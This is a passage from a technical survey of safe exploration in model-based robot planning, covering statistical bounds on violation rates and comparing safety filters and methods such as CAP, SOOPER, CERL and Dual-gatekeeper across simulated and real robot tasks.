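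A clean record proves less than it seems to. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of 300 independent episodes without a violation is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 1\%.$$

A single violation in the 300 episodes raises the upper limit on the violation rate to 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation. Suppose a warehouse robot makes 200 trips a day and its owner tolerates one contact a year. That rate is one contact in 73,000 trips, and confirming it would take about 219,000 episodes without a contact. Only a simulator can run that many, so the result depends on how well the simulator matches the warehouse.

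The episodes also have to be independent. Three hundred runs on ten floor plans provide less evidence than 300 runs on 300 floor plans, because a layout that makes the planner fail once will probably make it fail again.

Testing every level on the same episodes makes the comparison more precise. Suppose one level fails in 12 of 300 episodes and a stricter one in 6, and 5 of these failures happen in the same episodes. The comparison then depends on the eight episodes in which only one level failed, the looser level in seven and the stricter level in one. If the two levels were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 7% of the time, so even a halving of the failures can be due to chance.

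### When more margin stops helping

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (November 2026) includes a similar sweep, but over a fixed distance margin instead of a quantile level. Its planner must keep the robot's predicted position at least that far from every obstacle. A fixed margin adds the same caution everywhere, while a quantile adds more where the predictions are less certain. Raising either one leaves fewer plans that satisfy the safety constraint.

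The study used two simulated tasks in which a small robot drives to one goal after another. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and ends at the first violation. Point Goal 1 has eight hazards in a 3 by 3 metre area. Point Goal 2 has ten hazards and ten vases in a 4 by 4 metre area, and touching a vase also counts as a violation. The planner ran 30 episodes for each margin, using the same 30 layouts each time.

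| Task | Margin | Episodes with a violation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 0 m | 57% | 39–73% |
| Point Goal 1 | 0.5 m | 7% | 2–21% |
| Point Goal 2 | 0 m | 37% | 22–54% |
| Point Goal 2 | 0.1 m and 0.2 m | 13% each | 5–30% |
| Point Goal 2 | 0.5 m | 43% | 27–61% |

On Point Goal 1, violations fell as the margin grew. The average return peaked at 1.9 with a margin of 0.1 metres and dropped to 0.6 at 0.5 metres. A small margin increased the return, probably because a violation ends the episode and the robot gets no further reward.

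On Point Goal 2, the largest margin was no safer than having none, and the average return was negative. The lack of free space helps explain this. With a margin of 0.5 metres, each hazard blocks a circle of radius 0.7 metres and each vase one of 0.8 metres. The circles' combined area is more than twice that of the arena, compared with about 1.4 times on Point Goal 1. They overlap, so some free space remains, but often not enough for a route. The share of steps at which the planner found no safe plan nearby rose from 0% to 26%, and from 1% to 12% on Point Goal 1. It had no fallback, so at those steps it followed a plan that broke the margin.

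Two planners that search by random sampling produced very similar curves when using the same world models, so the shape of the curves seems to depend more on the margin and the model than on the search method.

Under the procedure above, a designer who tolerates a violation rate of 10% would have to reject every margin on both tasks, because even the 7% result is consistent with a true rate of 21%. By the formula above, 30 episodes can establish a rate below 10% only if none ends in a violation, and even then the upper bound is barely below 10%.

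With margins of at least 0.1 metres, 93–98% of violations came within ten steps of a plan that broke the safety condition in the model. A violation followed about one in 30 of the steps with such a plan, compared with one in 2,500 of the others. Running a fallback whenever a plan breaks the condition might therefore prevent many violations, but it would also often stop the robot unnecessarily, so the sweep should record how often the fallback runs.

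Planning further ahead seemed to help more than a larger margin. On Point Goal 1 with a margin of 0.2 metres, planning 20 steps ahead instead of 10 led to fewer violations and an average return of 2.3. But each planning step then took more than two seconds, and the study trained a separate world model for each horizon, so differences between the models may explain part of the gain.

### What each miss rate costs

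A stricter threshold rejects more unsafe actions but also more safe ones. Mootz and colleagues measured this effect in a simulation published in November 2026, in which a planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze. A safety filter checks each action, which consists of five pushes. An action is unsafe if the ball touches something during the pushes or while braking afterwards. One movable block can be detected only from the camera image, not from the ball's position and speed.

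The researchers calibrated each filter on unsafe examples so that it would accept at most a chosen share of them, called the miss rate. They compared three latent states as the filter's input. The first was the planner's own, from a world model trained without safety labels. The second came from the same type of world model, trained with safety labels as well. The third came from a separate encoder that learned only from the safety labels. For reference, they also gave a filter the true positions of the ball and the block. The table shows the share of safe actions that each filter refused.

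| Filter input | Miss rate 0.2% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent state | 67% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 11% | 4% |
| World model with safety labels | 64% | 43% | 32% | 20% | 11% | 4% |
| Separate safety encoder | 28% | 21% | 16% | 11% | 7% | 4% |
| True positions | 60% | 38% | 26% | 16% | 9% | 5% |

At a miss rate of 20%, the choice of input hardly affects how many safe actions the filter rejects. At 2%, the filter with the safety encoder rejects about half as many safe actions as the one that uses the planner's latent state, and at 0.2% the gap is 39 percentage points. The 0.2% result is the least certain because just one of the 598 unsafe calibration examples determines the threshold.

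The block explains much of the difference. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same action is unsafe in one and safe in the other. The planner's latent state was almost identical for both scenes of a pair. Its filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, so it never made the right decision in both. Adding safety labels to the world model raised the share of pairs with both decisions right from zero to only 10%, compared with 86% for the filter with the safety encoder.

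An average miss rate can hide how often a filter misses a particular hazard. All three filters accepted about 2% of unsafe actions overall. But the filter that used the planner's latent state accepted 15% of the actions that were unsafe only because of the block, compared with 3% for the filter that used the safety encoder.

Mootz and colleagues also measure how much caution a latent state requires of a filter before training one. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and calculate the overlap, which is the share of safe examples whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of the safe examples to avoid accepting any unsafe ones. With 100 groups of latent states, the overlap was 96–97% for the planner's latent state and 44–46% for the safety encoder. The trained filters refused far fewer actions because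 they can distinguish examples within a cell and because the researchers allowed them to accept some unsafe examples. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells, so it is useful for comparing latent states but not for predicting how often a filter will refuse actions.

The researchers then ran the planner with each filter at a miss rate of 2%. The first two columns cover the 109 episodes in which the ball could reach the goal, and the last two cover all 150.

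| Filter input | Reached the goal | Stopped short | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's latent state | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| World model with safety labels | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |
| True positions | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

With the safety encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter and had far fewer contacts. It reached almost twice as many goals as with the filter that used the planner's latent state, but had somewhat more contacts in total, 7% against 4%. The latent-state filter avoided part of those contacts by stopping the ball. The safety encoder's run also used a different classifier, which refused 19% of safe actions instead of 16%. The researchers calibrated every filter on random actions, so the 2% doesn't strictly apply to the actions a planner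 proposes.

A better cost model can therefore achieve performance that no choice of level could. Information alone isn't enough, though. The filter that used the true positions, which contain everything relevant to a collision, refused more safe actions than the one with the safety encoder, probably because the encoder had learned features from the labels that made the final classification easier. These results come from one maze and one type of world model, but for a designer whose sweep finds no acceptable level, they suggest improving the cost model's input features before giving up either safety or return.

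### Caution that blocks its own data

The discussion so far assumes that the models are fixed. If the robot keeps learning, the quantile level also affects what it learns, because the robot collects data only where the planner lets it go.

Suppose the robot knows little about a doorway. The cost model predicts a mean cost of 15, with a standard deviation of 8 from model uncertainty and 3 from outcome noise. The 95% quantile is

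$$15+1.645\sqrt{8^2+3^2}\approx 29.1,$$

so with a limit of 25 the planner rejects the doorway. A single trip with a cost of 15 would shrink the model uncertainty to 2.8 and the quantile to 21.8, and the planner would accept the doorway from then on. But it never makes that trip, and the doorway stays closed for good. The trip would have had a 12% chance of exceeding the limit.

Lowering the level for the whole building would let the planner choose paths through the doorway, but it would also make the planner less cautious about outcome noise, which more data cannot remove. Researchers have instead looked for ways to collect the missing data while staying cautious.

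*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes Dyna-SAuR, a method in which the permitted region grows as the robot works. Dyna-SAuR trains a safety filter inside a learned dynamics model and, like UNISafe, counts states where the model is too uncertain as failures. The robot then performs its task with this filter active. The data it collects make the model reliable over a wider region, so the next filter permits more.

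Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per run in ten simulated runs where a cart had to balance a pole and reach a goal. The goal was far outside the region that the first data covered, so the region had to grow a long way. On this task and on a walking figure with 17 state variables, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than the methods it was compared with. One of those methods, which had no safety mechanism, earned more reward than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks.

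The permitted region grew less for the walking figure, and its performance stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues conclude that the method is weak at expanding the region efficiently when there are many state variables. A robot that learns only from what it happens to do near the edge of a large space may never reach the important parts of it.

### Letting measured costs adjust the caution

*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents CAP, which adjusts its caution after every episode. It adds a penalty for uncertainty to the predicted safety cost of each step and accepts an action sequence only if

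$$\sum_t \gamma^t\,(c_t+\kappa\,u_t)\le d ,$$

where $u_t$ is a measure of uncertainty at step t and κ sets how much it counts. κ has a similar role to k in a test of the mean plus k standard deviations. After each episode, the algorithm compares the actual cost C with the limit:

$$\kappa\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \kappa+\eta\,(C-d)\bigr).$$

With d = 25 and η = 0.1, an episode that costs 35 raises κ by 1, and an episode that costs 15 lowers it by 1. If the planner has been too cautious, costs stay below the limit, κ falls, and the robot begins to enter less familiar areas.

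The paper also proves that a large enough penalty keeps every policy safe during training when there are finitely many states. In practice, that penalty is very large. For a grid of 64 squares with four possible moves, at 95% confidence, the formula gives an uncertainty of 0.89 for a move the agent has tried 100 times from the same square, while each step has a cost of 0 or 1. Reducing the uncertainty to 0.09 takes 10,000 tries. The researchers warn that the resulting constraint may be impossible for any policy to satisfy, so they keep the form of the penalty and use feedback to set its size.

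On 100 random grids, the adaptive version had no violations during training and came close to the best possible return. With κ fixed at zero, the agent eventually found the best policy but had the most violations while learning. Other fixed values led to violations and lower returns, because any one value was too small for some grids and too large for others.

Two harder simulations compared CAP with PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, which learn without a dynamics model. In HalfCheetah, a running robot has to keep its speed down. In Car-Racing, a car has to use only images to follow a track without skidding.

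| Task and method | Training episodes | Final return | Final cost | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (limit 152), CAP | 100 | 1,456 | 144 | 2% |
| HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | 1,437 | 151 | 11% |
| HalfCheetah, FOCOPS | 1,000 | 1,591 | 160 | 20% |
| Car-Racing (limit 0), CAP | 200 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 47% |
| Car-Racing, PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | −3.2 | 0.0 | 10% |
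| Car-Racing, FOCOPS | 1,000 | 23.4 | 0.8 | 58% |

The paper reports total violations, which favours CAP because CAP trained for far fewer episodes. The share of episodes with a violation is a fairer measure of how safely each method explored. By that measure CAP still did well on HalfCheetah, but on Car-Racing nearly half of its episodes included a skid. PPO-Lagrangian had all its violations in the first 200 episodes, about as many as CAP, and learned a policy that hardly drove.

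The rule for κ has two weaknesses. It adjusts κ only after the robot has incurred the cost, so it is unsuitable where even one violation is unacceptable. And when the limit d is zero, as in Car-Racing, C − d can never be negative, so κ can rise but never fall.

The uncertainty measure matters too. For HalfCheetah, $u_t$ is the largest outcome noise that any ensemble member predicts, so the penalty rises in unfamiliar states only if the predicted noise happens to be larger there. The image-based version instead uses disagreement between members.

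### Exaggerating the danger of untried actions

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, build the caution into the cost prediction itself. Their critic $Q_C$ estimates the probability that an action will eventually lead to a catastrophic failure, such as a walking robot falling over. Besides the usual prediction error, training minimises

$$w\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[Q_C]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Q_C]\bigr),$$

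where the first average is over recorded actions, the second is over actions that the current policy π would choose, and w sets the strength. Minimising this lowers the estimate for recorded actions and raises it for the policy's own choices. An action that the policy favours but has never tried therefore looks more dangerous than the data alone suggest. Once the robot has tried it often enough, it appears in both averages and the exaggeration largely cancels.

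Before each step, the algorithm draws up to 100 actions from the policy and looks for one whose estimate is below a threshold,

$$\epsilon=(1-\gamma)(\chi-\hat V),$$

where χ is the tolerated probability of failure per episode and $\hat V$ is the failure rate in the last round of training. For χ = 3%, γ = 0.99 and no recent failures, the threshold is 0.0003. If more than 3% of recent episodes failed, the threshold is negative. No probability can be below it, so the robot takes the least dangerous of the 100 actions until the failure rate has fallen. Like CAP, the method becomes stricter after bad results, but it can apply the stricter rule to individual actions.

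In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, the method reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task reward. One method in the comparison, which used an ensemble of critics to measure uncertainty, also reached a failure rate near zero, but much later in training.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues repeated the training with different values of χ, and so with different tolerated failure rates. Stricter values led to fewer failures and slower learning. Quite a few failures remained even at χ = 0, mostly early in training, when the critic was still inaccurate. Unless the designer supplies earlier data, some failures are unavoidable with this method, because the critic has no example of a failure until one happens.

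The paper also proves an upper bound on the failure probability after each policy update. The bound contains a term that grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 for γ = 0.99, so it is useful only if each update changes the policy very little or the critic overestimates by enough to cancel that term.

### Keeping a distance from the limit

As, Krause and Sukhija (2024), in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, introduce CERL, which, like LAMBDA, judges a policy's safety by the worst of several plausible models. The main difference is in how CERL enforces the limit. It maximises

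$$J(\pi)+\eta\,\log\bigl(d-J_{\text{worst}}(\pi)\bigr),$$

where J is the expected reward and $J_{\text{worst}}$ is the expected safety cost under the most pessimistic model. The logarithm falls without bound as that cost approaches the limit, which pushes the policy back. The push has the strength $\eta/(d-J_{\text{worst}})$. With a limit of 25, it is η/10 at a predicted cost of 15, η at 24 and 10η at 24.9. A Lagrange multiplier, by contrast, typically grows only after the predicted cost has exceeded the limit.

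In three simulated navigation tasks with camera images and more obstacles than usual, CERL kept the average cost within the limit of 25 throughout training. LAMBDA and Constrained Policy Optimization, a standard method without a world model, took about 1.5 million steps to meet the limit. At the end of training, LAMBDA earned slightly more reward than CERL on one task.

The comparison with LAMBDA suggests that a pessimistic estimate alone isn't enough to keep training safe. The researchers attribute the safety improvement to the barrier method, but CERL also estimates model uncertainty differently, which may explain part of it.

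The barrier's logarithm is undefined if the first policy already exceeds the limit, so in theory CERL needs a safe policy to start from. CERL limits only the average cost, so single episodes can exceed the limit. It also does little to expand the set of policies that it considers safe, which the researchers describe as a separate challenge that generally calls for exploration for its own sake.

### Exploring from a safe policy

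Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, take on that challenge with a method called SOOPER. It starts with a cautious policy that is safe but performs poorly, for example one from a simulator or from old data. At each step the learning policy proposes an action, and the robot takes it only if

$$c_{\text{so far}}+\gamma^t\,Q_c(s,a)<d .$$

Here $Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate, with a penalty for model uncertainty, of the cost of taking this action now and then following the cautious policy to the end. If an action fails the test, the cautious policy acts instead. Ignoring the discount, a robot that has used 10 units of its 25-unit cost budget can take an action with an estimate of 12, but not one with an estimate of 16. The test checks only whether the robot can still fall back on the cautious policy, so it can permit much bolder actions than a test of whether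 the new policy is safe in the long run.

The learning policy trains in simulation, where an episode ends as soon as this test would fail and the cautious policy would take over. The learning policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the cautious policy would earn from there, so it learns to avoid the handover whenever it can do better safely. It also earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Uncertainty therefore makes an action less likely to pass the safety test but increases its reward. The robot looks for informative places that it can still leave safely. It will visit places with little reward of their own if the data collected there could make a better route permissible.

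SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five simulated tasks where the cautious policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics. It matched or outperformed every other method that stayed within the limit. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres, it roughly doubled the return of the cautious policy over five training runs and met the constraint throughout.

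For the guarantee behind these results, Wendl and colleagues assume that the starting policy is safe under every model they consider plausible and that the true dynamics are among those models. If the simulator is further from reality than the designer believed, the starting policy, which serves as the fallback, may be unsafe. The constraint applies to the expected cost, so single trajectories could exceed the limit. In most of the simulations, the researchers checked the constraint by averaging over 128 trajectories.

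### Paying for information from a budget

If the bonus for uncertainty is too large, the robot keeps investigating things that no longer matter for its task. Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, make exploration a separate decision with a limited budget. Their method, Dual-gatekeeper, assumes that the designer knows the form of the dynamics but not some of the constants, such as the friction between tyres and road.

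A robot that drives carefully may learn almost nothing about an unknown constant θ, such as friction. If a manoeuvre produces a measurement Y = Fθ + v, where the error v is at most ε in size, the values of θ that fit the measurement span an interval of width 2ε/F. Suppose friction lies between 0.4 and 0.9 and ε is 0.05. Gentle braking with F = 0.1 leaves an interval of width 1, which may rule out nothing. Hard braking with F = 1 narrows the interval to 0.1, so the robot can plan with much less margin for the rest of the trip.

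At each planning step, Dual-gatekeeper generates pairs of plans. One plan in each pair makes an informative manoeuvre and then returns to the task, while the other skips the manoeuvre. Both have to pass a safety check that covers the constants still considered possible. The method then predicts how much more the informative plan would cost in task performance and adds this to what exploration has cost so far. If the total would exceed the budget, the robot doesn't explore. Among the affordable plans, it takes the one with the highest score

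$$e^{-\lambda T}\,\Delta\xi ,$$

where Δξ is the predicted reduction in uncertainty, T is the length of the manoeuvre and λ sets how strongly the method prefers to learn early.

Naveed and colleagues apply the method to a quadrotor with unknown air resistance and to a racing car with unknown tyre friction. The budget limits the predicted cost of exploring, so the actual cost can be higher. The method also assumes that the air resistance and friction constants stay the same throughout the mission. A wet patch on the track would break that assumption, and the narrow interval from the dry section would be misleading.

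### Matching the method to the cost of a failure

The experiments use different tasks and count violations differently, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. Each method's starting requirements are a better guide to choosing one.

| Method | Source of caution | What relaxes it | Needed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | Penalty on uncertain steps | Episodes that cost less than the limit | Some random experience |
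| Conservative Safety Critics | Exaggerated failure probability | Trying the policy's actions | Failures to learn from |
| Dyna-SAuR | Ban on uncertain states | Data from ordinary operation | Initial data and a definition of failure |
| CERL | Worst model and a barrier | Data from ordinary operation | A safe policy, in theory |
| SOOPER | Pessimistic cost of falling back | Bonus for informative states | A safe policy |
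| Dual-gatekeeper | Check over all possible constants | Planned manoeuvres within a budget | Known form of the dynamics |

CAP and Conservative Safety Critics suit simulators and sturdy robots, where a failure wastes little more than time. For a robot that works near people, SOOPER or Dual-gatekeeper is a better starting point, because both require a checked way out before the robot tries anything new. In the doorway example, a designer could apply the same principle by letting the robot enter slowly, with a supervisor present and room to back out, then returning to the normal 95% test once the robot has collected the data.

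Each retraining changes the cost model's predictions, so the violation rate at a given quantile level changes too. Once new data reduce the model's uncertainty, the 98% quantile may be much closer to the mean than in the original sweep, and the planner will accept trajectories it used to reject. The designer should keep the tolerable violation rate the same and repeat the sweep with the new model.
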